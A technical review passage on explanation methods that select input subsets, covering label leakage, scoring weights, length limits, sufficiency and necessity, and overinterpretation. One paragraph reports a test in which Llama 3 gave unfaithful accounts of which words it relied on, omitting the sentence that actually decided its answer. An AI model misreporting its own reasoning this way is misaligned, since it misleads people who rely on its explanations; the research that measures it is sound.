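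Leakage can also let a selector leave out a feature that determines which other features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If it is abnormal, a heart scan best predicts whether a patient with chest pain will die. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more informative. A selector can show the predictor only the relevant image, because the choice of image reveals the troponin result. On three artificial datasets with a feature like this, REAL-X always selected it, while the joint methods did so 24% to 62% of the time. However, REAL-X selected more irrelevant features than INVASE or BASE-X. On one dataset they made up 10.7% of its selections, compared with 1.3% for the other two.

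### A formal definition of encoding

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a general definition. ("Encoding" is their word for what this section calls label leakage. They use "label leakage" for methods that also receive the true label.) An explanation method does not encode if, for essentially every subset S and set of values a that it shows,

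Pr(y | x_S = a, and the method chose S) = Pr(y | x_S = a)

If the two sides differ for more than a negligible share of explanations, the method encodes. In the review example, with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, the left side is 1 for a positive review and the right side is 0.5.

The definition also covers post-hoc searches, because they use the whole input to choose S, and it applies even when the selected words look like good evidence. For example, given the review "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", a method might use "not great" to classify the review as negative and then select "terrible", which is usually a stronger sign of a negative review but here describes the day.

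Puli and colleagues then define two standards for a score that detects encoding. A weak detector gives its best possible score only to explanations that don't encode. A strong detector scores every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one. They prove that ROAR, an older test that retrains a model on masked inputs, meets neither standard, and that EVAL-X is a weak detector but not a strong one.

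Their proof uses three fair coins, A, B and C. With 90% probability, the label copies A if C is heads and B if C is tails. A leaking method shows A when C is heads and B when C is tails, but never shows C. Someone who knows only that A is heads should give the label "heads" a probability of 0.7, because A is the relevant coin only half the time. Also knowing that the method chose A raises that probability to 0.9.

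EVAL-X scores a method by the average log-probability of the true label given only the values shown. The leaking method scores 0.9·ln 0.7 + 0.1·ln 0.3 = −0.441. The table compares it with two methods that don't encode.

| What the method shows | Coins | EVAL-X | Leakage | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B, depending on C | 1 | −0.441 | 0.102 | −2.48 |
| always A | 1 | −0.611 | 0 | −0.611 |
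| C and the coin it points to | 2 | −0.325 | 0 | −0.325 |

The honest two-coin explanation gets the best EVAL-X score, but the leaking method beats the honest one-coin explanation. STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose instead, subtracts a penalty for leakage:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α·leakage

Leakage here is the mutual information between the label and whether the method chose S, given the values in S. It is zero exactly when the method doesn't encode. The table uses α = 20, as in the paper's experiments. For any pair of an encoding and a non-encoding method, a large enough α provably ranks the two correctly, but no single value is guaranteed to work for every pair. In practice, a trained model has to estimate the leakage, and a large α magnifies the errors in that estimate.

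The test used pictures made of four patches. A colour patch determined which of two animal photos set the label. EVAL-X scored a leaking method that showed only the relevant animal (−0.41) higher than a non-leaking one that always showed the same photo (−0.61). STRIPE-X reversed the order, scoring the leaking method −0.87 and the non-leaking one −0.61.

Puli and colleagues also found leakage in explanations by the language model Llama 3. They gave it invented reviews with one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film. Some reviews ended with "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". They prompted the model to list every word it had relied on. On more than 70% of the reviews, it listed the adjective that applied to the film but not the closing sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its explanations had a STRIPE-X score of −2.78, far below −0.69, the minimum expected here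 for a non-encoding explanation. The test used one model, one prompt and artificial text, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

### How a size penalty rewards leakage

Jethani and colleagues give a theoretical reason to avoid strong sparsity penalties. They prove that the optimal selector never chooses more than one feature if the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the selector and predictor are trained together under a penalty that rises with the number of features selected. On MNIST, selecting at most one pixel gives 785 possible patterns, far more than are needed to encode ten digits. With only two classes, 785 patterns could signal the model's probability to within 0.001, so a selector that leaks the prediction through its choice of pixel could also pass a confidence-matching test.

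The coins show how the penalty changes the best choice. Under joint training, the predictor can learn that being shown A means C was heads. The leaking method then scores −0.325 − λ and the honest two-coin method −0.325 − 2λ, so leaking is better for any λ above zero, and its advantage grows with λ. REAL-X's separate predictor removes that advantage only while the penalty is small. The honest method still scores −0.325 − 2λ and the leaking one now scores −0.441 − λ, so leaking wins once λ exceeds 0.116. (Above about 0.25, showing nothing is better still.)

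These calculations describe ideal solutions, which real training may not reach. There is less experimental evidence, but it agrees with them. When Puli and colleagues limited REAL-X to one feature on artificial data similar to the coins, its selections matched the leaking method's on at least 80% of inputs. When they limited it to one patch of the animal pictures, the selections matched on every picture. Jethani and colleagues had used other data with a similar structure and found that REAL-X always selected the controlling feature when they tuned its penalty for accuracy. These results suggest that the tight limit caused the leakage. But both papers report them at only one setting per method and dataset, so they don't show how quickly leakage grows as the penalty rises.

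### Random filler as a remedy

*Hide&Seek* proposes a different fix from Jethani and colleagues, objecting that REAL-X's predictor has to handle every possible subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. *Hide&Seek* returns to training the selector and predictor together, but replaces the features the selector removes with random values drawn from the data, so the selector can't pass information to the predictor through a pattern of blanks. The paper argues that leakage is impossible if the altered inputs are distributed exactly like real ones.

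That argument doesn't cover one way the selector can reveal the label to the predictor. Suppose half the labels in a table are heads and half are tails, and one column contains fair coin flips unrelated to the label. The selector keeps a flip when it matches the label and replaces it with a fresh flip when it doesn't. The column still looks like fair coin flips, but it now matches the label 75% of the time, because half the replacements match by chance. A predictor could therefore be 75% accurate using a column that originally contained no evidence about the label, and the selector would keep only half a feature per input on average.

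This code is weaker than the one in the review example, and selectors may rarely learn it. *Hide&Seek* reports no leakage in its experiments, even with highly correlated features. Random filler makes leakage harder but doesn't rule it out, so a selector trained this way still needs to be checked with a model that wasn't used to train it.

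## Setting the weights between the terms

The size penalty that can push a selector towards leakage is one weight, and most methods have several. In J, β weights the penalty for a mismatch in confidence and λ weights the penalty for length. Neither has a correct value, because the choice depends on what the reader wants from an explanation, but both can determine which words the reader sees.

### Reweighting the four-word review

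With λ = 0.4, the two leading candidates for "superb acting, slow ending" score as follows:

| β | J for {superb} | J for {superb, slow} |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 − 0.17 − 0.10 = 0.70 | 0.81 − 0.01 − 0.20 = 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.97 − 0.34 − 0.10 = 0.53 | 0.81 − 0.02 − 0.20 = 0.59 |

The selected explanation changes at β = 1.625, where both candidates score about 0.594. Changing β doesn't alter the model or the review, but β must be above 1.625 for the reader to learn that "slow" mattered.

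{superb} beats {superb, slow} whenever β is below 1 + 1.5625λ, so the switching point rises with λ, from 1.16 at λ = 0.1 to 2.56 at λ = 1. Someone who raises the weight on brevity may therefore have to raise β too to keep the same explanation.

Even with no length penalty, {superb} scores highest for any β below 1. Once p(S) is above p(x), each extra 0.01 of confidence adds 0.01 to the first term of J and subtracts 0.01β through the second, so the slope of the score is 1 − β. Below p(x), the slope is 1 + β. A β of 0.5 therefore halves the reward for excess confidence. At β = 1, every candidate with a probability of at least 0.80 scores exactly 0.80 before the length penalty, so the shortest one wins. A score with a confidence-matching term can therefore still favour overconfident subsets. Without the separate p(S) term, any positive β would penalise both overconfidence and underconfidence.

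The next table shows the best of the five candidates as λ rises.

| λ | Best at β = 1 | Best at β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | {superb} | all four words |
| 0.4 | {superb} | {superb, slow} |
| 1 | {superb} | {superb} |
| 2.5 | no words | {superb} |
| 3 | no words | no words |

At β = 1, the empty explanation is selected once λ exceeds 2.4. Before the length penalty, {superb} is better than the empty explanation by 0.60, but keeping one word of four adds a penalty of 0.25λ.

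Because J measures size as a share of the input, the penalty per selected word is λ/4 here but λ/100 in a 100-word review. A λ chosen on short snippets may therefore allow far more words on full reviews. Lei and colleagues penalised the number of words instead, so their penalty per word is the same in any text.

### Equal weights

The simplest choice is to weight all the terms equally, as Atanasova and colleagues did by adding their extra losses without separate weights. But equal weights don't give terms equal influence when their ranges differ. Across the five candidates for the review, the size term ranges from 0 to 1 and the confidence mismatch only from 0 to 0.30, so with equal weights the size term can change the score more than three times as much.

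Dividing each term by its range would put the terms on a common scale. But the range depends on which candidates are compared, so adding one very bad candidate would change the balance between the others.

### Tuning the weights on held-out data

A common alternative is to try several weights and keep the setting that does best on held-out data, which requires choosing a criterion for "best". In *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) selected models by prediction error, which favours explanations that help the model predict. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) tuned for agreement with human annotations, which favours plausible explanations. Neither criterion directly tests whether a subset of the input reproduces the model's confidence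 on the full input.

*UNIREX* tunes for a balance of faithfulness, plausibility and task performance. It trains a classifier together with an extractor that scores each word, using

loss = task loss + α_c·comprehensiveness loss + α_s·sufficiency loss + α_p·plausibility loss

The plausibility loss measures disagreement with the words people marked. The search covered 0.5, 0.7 and 1.0 for each weight, which makes 27 combinations. The lowest value tested, 0.5, usually worked best for both faithfulness weights, so smaller weights might have done better.

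To compare the combinations, *UNIREX* first puts every metric on a scale from 0 to 1:

normalised score = (score − worst score) / (best score − worst score)

It averages the normalised scores within each of the three aims, then averages the three results with equal weight. Rescaling scores by their range always makes the outcome depend on which methods are compared. In an invented example with two aims, method A has a faithfulness of 0.30 and an accuracy of 90%, and method B has 0.20 and 94%. They tie at 0.5, because each is best on one aim and worst on the other. If someone adds method C, with 0.25 and 50%, A rises to 0.95 and B stays at 0.5, because the four-point difference in accuracy between them is now a small part of the range.

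On this composite score, the best versions of *UNIREX* beat the strongest competing methods by an average of 32.9% across five text datasets. The raw scores show the trade-offs more clearly. On the film-review snippets in SST, adding the faithfulness losses to a version trained for plausibility but not faithfulness raised comprehensiveness from 0.142 to 0.319 and reduced the sufficiency gap from 0.255 to 0.167, but lowered accuracy from 94.9% to 93.8%. Many users would accept losing about one point of accuracy to more than double comprehensiveness.

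The two faithfulness losses also affect each other. The table shows results on SST with one or both of these losses, for a version whose classifier and extractor share most of their parameters. All three rows include the plausibility loss.

| Faithfulness losses | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency gap | Agreement with people | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.350 | 0.310 | 82.79 | 93.59 |
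| Sufficiency only | 0.166 | 0.152 | 83.74 | 94.16 |
| Both | 0.302 | 0.113 | 82.55 | 93.68 |

Training for sufficiency alone gave a worse sufficiency gap than training for both. Setting α_c to zero would therefore be a mistake even for someone who cares only about sufficiency, at least on this dataset.

In another test, replacing the usual margin loss, which rewards extra confidence up to a limit, with the absolute difference raised the sufficiency gap from 0.113 to 0.143. Because the gap also rewards excess confidence, this result doesn't show which loss matches the model's confidence better.

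A user study shows the risk of tuning to a proxy for what people need. Highlights from A2R+P, a competing method, closely matched those marked by humans, so their automatic plausibility scores were high. But when five people used the highlights to guess which of two labels the model had predicted, they were right only 41% of the time. The highlights often supported the correct label when the model had predicted the wrong one.

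### Setting a length instead of a weight

A reader may know that an explanation should be about a tenth of the text without knowing which λ produces that length. Bastings and colleagues let the user specify the share of text to select, r, and adjust λ during training to reach it:

maximise over λ, minimise over the model: prediction loss + λ·(expected share selected − r)

If the model selects too much, λ rises and increases the penalty on length. As written, the formula also lets λ become negative when the model selects too little, which rewards longer selections. This technique is called Lagrangian relaxation, and λ is a Lagrange multiplier. A second target and multiplier in the formula can control how often the selection starts and stops.

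On the beer reviews that Lei and colleagues used, Bastings and colleagues' models selected the specified 13% of the words for appearance and 7% each for smell and palate. Of the selected words, 98.1% for appearance, 96.8% for smell and 89.8% for palate fell within the human marking. A reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' model reached 94.8%, 95.1% and 80.5% at the same lengths. Bastings and colleagues also changed how the model draws its masks, so the better selections may not be due to the length target.

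In *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization*, Gallego-Posada, Ramirez and colleagues (2022) compared penalties and targets more directly. They studied pruning, where training switches off parts of a neural network. This shrinks the network rather than the input, but the mathematical problem is similar. On a set of small photos, more than 80% of the network's removable parts stayed active while the penalty weight rose by several orders of magnitude. The share then dropped suddenly to below 40%. Finding a weight that kept 60% active could have taken a long time.

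Their alternative sets an upper limit on the active share and updates the multiplier after each training step:

new λ = max(0, λ + η·(active share − limit))

The step size η sets how fast λ changes. For a larger image classifier, limits of 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% produced active shares of 90.4%, 70.8%, 50.2% and 30.3%. A limit controls the trade-off but does not remove it, since the error rate rose as the networks got smaller, from 23.9% for the full network to 24.7% at the loosest limit and 29.7% at the tightest.

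This update can keep λ high long after the network has met the limit. Suppose η is 0.1, the limit is 10% and the active share stays at 40% for ten steps. λ rises by 0.03 a step to 0.30. If the share then falls to 8%, λ shrinks by only 0.002 a step and keeps pushing the share down. Gallego-Posada and colleagues solve this by resetting λ to zero as soon as the network meets the limit.

Limits and penalties also treat short solutions differently. A penalty rewards each item removed, whereas a limit gives no reward for removing more items once the solution is within it. With a limit of three words, a method would choose a three-word subset over a two-word one even if it improved the other terms only slightly. A reader who wants the shortest adequate explanation would still need a penalty.

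### A prior on length

Paranjape and colleagues build the target into the loss in another way. Their method derives from the information bottleneck, a principle for compressing an input while keeping what it reveals about the label. A selector gives each sentence j a probability θ_j of being kept, and the user chooses a prior π, the share of sentences expected to matter. Training minimises

task loss + w·(sum over sentences of KL_j)

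KL_j = θ_j·ln(θ_j/π) + (1 − θ_j)·ln((1 − θ_j)/(1 − π))

If people marked 10% of the text in similar documents, π can be set to 0.1. Otherwise, the user has to tune it. With π = 0.1, a sentence that the selector keeps with probability 0.1 adds nothing to the penalty, one that it always drops adds 0.11, and one that it always keeps adds 2.30. Training will therefore move a sentence's probability away from 0.1 only if this lowers the task loss by more than it raises the weighted penalty. This penalty pushes each θ_j towards π, rather than towards zero as an ordinary size penalty does. The weight w still matters, because it sets how much the task loss must fall to justify a given departure from π.

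The experiments compared the prior with an ordinary size penalty and with a penalty that applies only above the target length. Each cell gives task performance, then agreement with human marking.

| Dataset | Full text (task only) | Ordinary penalty | Penalty above target | Prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 89.5 | 83.1 / 44.0 | 83.3 / 44.9 | 84.7 / 45.5 |
| MultiRC | 66.8 | 59.7 / 20.4 | 61.7 / 21.8 | 62.1 / 24.3 |
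| Film reviews | 91.0 | 78.6 / 34.7 | 81.8 / 34.4 | 84.0 / 39.6 |
| BoolQ | 65.6 | 62.5 / 12.8 | 63.7 / 14.3 | 65.2 / 16.5 |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 52.1 | 38.9 / 6.3 | 44.7 / 8.0 | 46.3 / 10.0 |

The prior did best on every dataset, but switching the ordinary penalty off at the target achieved nearly two thirds of the prior's average improvement in task performance over that penalty. Having a target seems to matter more than deriving it from information theory.

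At test time, Paranjape and colleagues kept a fixed share of the highest-scoring sentences, so their results compare which sentences each method ranked highest and give little evidence of how well each loss controls length. Training the selectors required no human marking, but tuning them for agreement with people did, so the same procedure wouldn't work on a dataset that nobody had marked.

### Fixing the length after training

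In *MaskLoRA* (Rafiuddin, 2026), the length of an explanation barely depends on the training weights. The method adds a small trainable component to a frozen language model and scores each token by how much the component changes the model's internal representation of it. The user then chooses what share of tokens to keep, and a "budget controller" sets a threshold that this share of tokens in a calibration set exceeds. In new texts, the method keeps every token that scores above the threshold.

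On three test sets chosen to be unlike the training data, the average share of tokens kept was within 0.5 percentage points of the target, for targets of 70%, 50% and 30%. The share may still vary widely between texts. Keeping a fixed number of top-scoring tokens would control sparsity in each text separately.

The training loss still has weights for sparsity, for the KL divergence between the predictions on the full and shortened texts, and for a term meant to concentrate the selection on high-scoring tokens. As printed, a positive weight on the last term would penalise keeping those tokens, so the sign may be a mistake. Halving or doubling the first two weights changed accuracy on one task by at most 0.2 points, but this doesn't show that the method kept the same words at each setting.

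With half the tokens kept, removing the KL term almost doubled the divergence, from 0.071 to 0.140. But Rafiuddin's sufficiency score, which compares task performance on the shortened and full texts, fell only from 99.2% to 98.9%. Anyone tuning the KL weight by this coarse score would conclude that the term hardly mattered.

A method can also use a limit for one property and a penalty for another. *SSplain* (Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues, 2025) explains a classifier that detects an eye disease in premature babies. It limits the explanation to half of the non-black pixels and penalises differences between neighbouring mask values, which favours continuous stretches of blood vessel. The algorithm alternates between improving the mask by gradient descent and moving it towards a copy with only the allowed number of non-zero pixels. The smoothness weight is 0.00001, but it multiplies a sum over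 roughly 100,000 pairs of neighbouring pixels, so the weight alone doesn't show whether smoothness had much influence.

### Changing the weights during the search

*Adaptive Group-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Time-Series Rehabilitation Data* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the weights in response to progress. Its explanations are counterfactuals, which show what would have to change for the model to make a different prediction. A patient does a knee exercise wearing eight motion sensors, the model labels it "incorrect", and the method looks for a small change to the sensor readings that would change the label to "correct".

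The loss has separate weights for reaching the target class, changing few readings and changing them smoothly. After each step, the method checks whether the target class has reached a set probability, 0.75 in the main version. If it has, the weight for reaching the class falls by 5% and the other two rise by 5%. If it hasn't, all three move the other way. Every weight stays between 0.1 and 2.0. (A fourth weight governs the choice among groups of sensor channels.)

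The starting weights matter less under this rule, because a search can last 5,000 steps and a weight of 1.0 needs only 15 steps in a row to reach the upper limit or 45 to reach the lower one. The probability threshold and the two limits have more influence on the result. The user still has to choose these, but a threshold of 0.75 is easier to interpret than a weight of 0.75.

On 150 exercises, the best version succeeded 94.7% of the time and changed an average of 18.0 of the 48 sensor channels. An earlier method succeeded 90.0% of the time and changed 23.2 channels. The difference in success is seven exercises in a single run. The new method also grouped the channels and learned which groups to use, so the comparison doesn't show what the changing weights contributed.

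### Letting the user choose

Verma, Deshmukh and Dasgupta (2026), in *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection*, leave the weights to the user. They contrast this with Zorro, which fixes the balance inside one score. Their method explains neural networks that classify whole graphs, such as molecules, by selecting a connected part of the graph. It maximises

w_f·fidelity + w_i·interpretability + w_s·stability

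where the three weights add up to 1. Size has no weight, because the user sets a maximum number of links instead.

Fidelity is the harmonic mean of confidence matching, 1 − |p(x) − p(S)|, and the absolute value of comprehensiveness, |p(x) − p(x∖S)|. The harmonic mean stays low if either value is low. For example, the harmonic mean of 0.99 and 0.30 is about 0.46, while their ordinary average is 0.645.

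Interpretability measures how well the selected part matches familiar shapes, such as chemical groups, from a library the user supplies. Each shape counts in proportion to how much more common it is in the predicted class than in the other class, so shapes typical of the other class count against the explanation.

Stability is harder to optimise. It measures how similar the explanation is to the explanations of slightly altered graphs, but those depend on the explanations of further altered graphs, and so on. Verma and colleagues stop this regress by working in two stages:

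1. Find the best explanation for the original graph and for ten altered copies, using only fidelity and interpretability.
2. Search the original graph again, now with credit for similarity to the explanations from the first stage. Those that scored well in the first stage count for more.

### When the stated weights aren't the real ones

The terms have different units, so Verma and colleagues rescale them before applying the weights. They divide fidelity by 0.1 on every dataset. They leave interpretability as it is on most datasets and divide it by 1,000 on one. The default weights are 0.833 for fidelity and 0.083 for each of the others, a stated preference of 10 to 1 for fidelity over interpretability.

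The terms' contributions are much further apart than their weights. On BA-2Motif, a set of 1,000 artificial graphs, the average rescaled fidelity is 6.81 and the average interpretability is 1.10. Multiplying these by the weights gives contributions of 5.67 and 0.092, a ratio of about 61 to 1. On MUTAG, a set of 188 molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations, the paper reports a ratio of 24 to 1, though the averages in its own table imply about 32 to 1.

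Even these ratios don't measure influence exactly. If every candidate had a fidelity of 6.81, fidelity would contribute a lot to the total but wouldn't affect which candidate was selected. Measuring a term's influence would require knowing how much it varies among the candidates for the same graph.

The interpretability term also contains hidden weights, which no setting of the three main weights would correct. The shape-matching program can't distinguish single from double bonds, so it treats two pairs of shapes in the MUTAG library as identical and counts each of them twice. On the dataset where interpretability had to be divided by 1,000, star shapes appear so often that they far outweigh the other two shapes in the library.

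### Why a trade-off appears on one dataset

To see what the weights do, Verma and colleagues limited explanations to ten links and tried many settings. In one sweep, they drew random sets of three weights. In the other, they fixed the stability weight at one third and varied fidelity's share of the rest:

ρ = w_f / (w_f + w_i)

On MUTAG, fidelity rose and interpretability fell as ρ increased, but not at a constant rate:

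- Below about 0.27, fidelity improved while interpretability stayed the same.
- Between 0.27 and 0.64, fidelity improved at the expense of interpretability.
- Above 0.64, fidelity stopped improving and interpretability kept falling.

Fidelity and interpretability trade off only when ρ is between 0.27 and 0.64. Below that range, a user could gain fidelity without losing interpretability, and above it the reverse is true. The default weights give a ρ of 0.91, well above the range, although the default stability weight is lower than the one in this sweep. In a separate test with up to 12 links, removing interpretability from the default score changed fidelity by less than 0.01, which was within the variation between runs. This would be expected if fidelity had already levelled off.

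On BA-2Motif, fidelity and interpretability rose and fell together, so there was no such trade-off. Verma and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape libraries. Every BA-2Motif graph contains one of two planted shapes, a house or a ring, and that shape determines the label. The library consists of exactly those two shapes, and the classifier is 100% accurate, so the part of the graph the model needs is also the part the user expects. MUTAG's library has about twenty distinct chemical shapes that are only loosely related to the classifier's decisions, so a familiar shape and a faithful explanation can be different parts of the molecule.

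This explanation is convincing, but the two datasets differ in many other ways. Rerunning BA-2Motif with a library of irrelevant shapes would test it directly. If the explanation is right, artificial datasets with planted answers are poorly suited to studying trade-offs, because they can make faithfulness and plausibility look compatible when they aren't.

On MUTAG, the stability weight w_s had little effect. The weight ρ alone accounted for 68% to 95% of the variation in the three scores, and adding w_s raised that by at most six percentage points. One reason may be that the stability score gives more credit for resembling explanations with high fidelity and interpretability, so it isn't independent of those two properties. On BA-2Motif, w_s had a larger effect on fidelity. Adding it raised the share of variation that the weights accounted for from 26% to 46% under one similarity measure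 and from 34% to 44% under the other.

User-set weights make the trade-offs visible, but a user who sees the results can keep adjusting the weights until they get the explanation they prefer.

### Subsets that no weight can select

Suppose a method must choose one of three candidate subsets, and the goal is a small confidence gap, |p(x) − p(S)|, with few features. It picks the subset with the lowest value of gap + μ·(number of features), where μ is the length weight.

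| Features | Confidence gap | Score at μ = 0.04 | Score at μ = 0.08 | Score at μ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

No value of μ selects the two-feature subset. It beats the one-feature subset only when μ is below 0.05, and the three-feature subset only when μ is above 0.11. As μ rises past 0.08, the choice switches from three features to one. A limit of two features does select the two-feature subset, because its gap of 0.12 is the smallest within the limit.

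All three subsets are on the Pareto front, since none can be improved on one score without getting worse on the other. But a weighted sum can reach only the parts of the front that don't bulge towards worse scores. Halfway between the one-feature and three-feature subsets, the gap would be 0.09. The middle subset's gap is larger, so some other candidate has a better total whatever the weights. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this limitation at every setting of the weights, and Gallego-Posada and colleagues note that some limits correspond to no penalty weight.

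Whether skipping the middle subset matters depends on why the user wants a short explanation. If each feature takes a reader the same effort to understand, skipping it is correct. Going from three features to two adds 0.11 to the gap, while going from two to one adds only 0.05, so anyone willing to make the first cut should also make the second. But if a form has space for exactly two reasons, the middle subset is the best one, and no choice of weights in a weighted sum will select it.

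Besides a limit, Verma and colleagues suggest Chebyshev scoring, which scores each subset by its worst weighted term instead of the total. In the example, the score could be the larger of the gap and 0.06 times the number of features. The three subsets would then score 0.17, 0.12 and 0.18, and the method would choose the second, which has the lowest score.

Similarly, in the four-word review, no value of λ selects {superb} once β exceeds 21, and the choice jumps from {superb, slow} to no words. With so few candidates, a method could show the whole front for size and confidence gap: no words, {superb}, {superb, slow} and the full review. {superb, acting, slow} is not on the front because {superb, slow} is both shorter and closer to the model's original confidence.

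## How scoring choices favour or distort explanations

Even with the weights fixed, two subsets can tie for the best score. Suppose a loan model refuses anyone whose income is low or whose postcode has a low rating, and an applicant has both. {income} and {postcode} are each logically sufficient for the refusal. The two subsets have the same size, model confidence and stability, so no weights can separate them. A tie-break then decides whether the applicant hears about the postcode. If the software returns the first subset it finds, the explanation depends on the order of the columns in the lender's table.

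Suppose the lender names only income. The applicant gets a raise and reapplies, but the lender refuses again because the applicant's postcode hasn't changed. Nobody outside the lender learns that the model penalises people for where they live, which may be a proxy for ethnicity.

### When several subsets are sufficient

A problem can have several sufficient subsets, an ambiguity that *ReasonX* (2026) lists among their limitations. *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning* (Tsui, Ye et al., 2026) argues that most nontrivial problems have several minimal sufficient sets, and gives the example of a server that goes down if its power supply fails, if both its disks fail, or if one disk and the CPU fail. A search that penalises size will find {power} and miss the two pairs, but someone trying to prevent the next outage needs to know all three causes.

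Their method trains a model to propose many sets at once. Each successful set earns credit for the combinations it alone shows to be sufficient. Suppose one batch contains {power}, {power, disk 1} and {disk 1, disk 2}. Of the 16 possible combinations of four faults, {power} earns credit for four and {disk 1, disk 2} for two. {power, disk 1} earns nothing, because {power} already covers every combination that includes both faults. On logic problems with known answers, this method found most of the minimal sets, while methods that scored each proposal separately found at most a quarter. The credit rule assumes that sufficiency is monotone, so it may fail for methods that delete or mask features.

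The deletion search SIS would be enough to find both of the loan model's reasons, but it would miss some of the server's faults because some of the pairs share a disk.

Showing only one of several valid explanations may be acceptable. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found many different circuits inside tiny neural networks that each reproduced the whole network's behaviour perfectly. They suggest having many explanations may not matter if an explanation only has to help people predict or control the model. But the explanation {income} doesn't meet even that standard for the loan applicant, who can't overturn the refusal by changing income alone.

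### Adding necessity to sufficiency

Bharti, Yi and Sulam (2025), in *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)*, require the subset to be necessary as well as sufficient. In this report's notation, they look for a subset of at most k features that minimises

α·|p(x) − p(S)| + (1 − α)·|p(x∖S) − p(∅)|

The first term is confidence matching. The second is zero when the features outside S give the model no more information than an empty input would. The weight α, between 0 and 1, balances the two terms.

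For the loan model, suppose the removal rule samples missing features from a population in which a fifth of people have a low income and, independently, a fifth have a low-rated postcode. When every feature is missing, the model refuses the loan 36% of the time.

| Subset | Sufficiency term | Necessity term | Score at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| {income} | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| {postcode} | 0 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
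| {income, postcode} | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pair now ranks first, and the applicant learns about both problems. But if the form has space for only one reason, k is 1 and the tie returns. A length penalty above 0.32 per feature would also restore the tie.

The weight α also determines how tightly a low total score limits each term. Bharti and colleagues prove that a subset with a total score of ε has a sufficiency term of at most ε/α and a necessity term of at most ε/(1 − α). With a score of 0.05 and α at 0.9, the sufficiency term can't exceed 0.056, but the necessity term could be as high as 0.5.

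They tested the idea on brain scans, using a network that detects bleeding. In the scans they show, the sufficient subset covered one or two haemorrhages but never all of them, while the necessary subset covered at least part of every one. A doctor who saw only the sufficient subset could easily think that the model had missed the others. In one scan, masking the necessary subset lowered the model's output to about 0.64, its output for an average image. That still leans towards "haemorrhage", so masking a "necessary" subset may not change the diagnosis. "Necessary" means only that, without the subset, the rest of the scan adds nothing to the model's default output.

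Bharti and colleagues also explained a classifier that detects smiles in photos of celebrities. The sufficient subset was the mouth. When they removed only the mouth and had an image generator fill the gap, it consistently produced another smile. The necessary subset also included the dimples and eyes, and when they removed all of these, about half of the generated faces had no smile. This shows that features outside the mouth also indicate a smile, but not whether the classifier uses the eyes or only the generator does.

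On both image datasets, several standard explanation methods found sufficient subsets but none found necessary ones, partly because these methods don't optimise for necessity. Subsets that combined sufficiency and necessity were also larger, so adding necessity to the score makes explanations less sparse.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) argues that necessary reasons suit people better than sufficient ones because they are usually fewer and shorter. Its main example has one necessary reason and eight sufficient ones. But it notes that necessary reasons don't always exist. In the loan example, neither a low income nor a low-rated postcode is necessary by itself, because the model would still refuse the applicant without it.

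### Subsets that look like noise

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, used SIS to find small sets of pixels that kept image classifiers at least 99% confident. On CIFAR-10, the sets averaged less than 5% of the image and looked like scattered dots. Carter and colleagues call this "overinterpretation", meaning that a model is highly confident in a class because of pixels that mean nothing to people.

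They then kept the top 5% of pixels in every image and blacked out the rest. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three networks. The last two columns are for new networks trained only on these fragments.

| Network | Full images | Chosen 5% | Random 5% | Trained on chosen 5% | Trained on random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 10.0 | 92.5 | 50.3 |
| ResNet18 | 95.2 | 94.8 | 10.1 | 95.0 | 51.3 |
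| VGG16 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 10.0 | 92.6 | 53.7 |

Four people classified the chosen fragments correctly 19.2% of the time, compared with 10% expected from guessing. The networks' confidence was on average 0.01 to 0.04 higher on the fragments than on the full images, so most of the fragments would score highly even under confidence matching.

Carter and colleagues conclude from the retraining that the fragments contain real patterns in the data and the networks weren't just overconfident on strange inputs. Label leakage weakens this argument, because they chose the pixels to preserve the original network's prediction, and the arrangement of those pixels could reveal that prediction to a new network whatever their colours. Other networks trained on full images classified one ResNet18's fragments with only 26% to 29% accuracy. This is as consistent with leakage as with their view that each network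 relies on different patterns. Random pixels can't leak the label, so the 50% to 54% in the last column must come from real information in the image. Training a network on the positions of the chosen pixels, without their colours, would show how much of the remaining accuracy comes from leakage.

Carter and colleagues argue that the strange explanations accurately show what the model relies on. If a model relies on meaningless pixels, a faithful method should show them, and a method that favours sensible-looking regions would hide the problem. This is a good argument against judging explanations by how plausible they look. Some of their ImageNet results are also useful warnings. The sufficient pixels for "pizza" were mostly the plate and table, and those for "traffic light" included sky.

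A sufficient subset shows only that the model can reach its prediction from those pixels, not that it did so when given the whole image. For ResNet20, the chosen pixels clustered along the bottom edge of the image, which Carter and colleagues traced to how the search broke ties. A faster version of the search also found subsets near the edges. Carter and colleagues checked every subset and found them all sufficient, but which pixels were chosen still depended partly on the search method, so it would be a mistake to read a map of them as a map of the pixels the network relies on.

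Like Feng and colleagues' shortened questions, the subsets reveal a real flaw in the model but may be poor explanations of its correct predictions.

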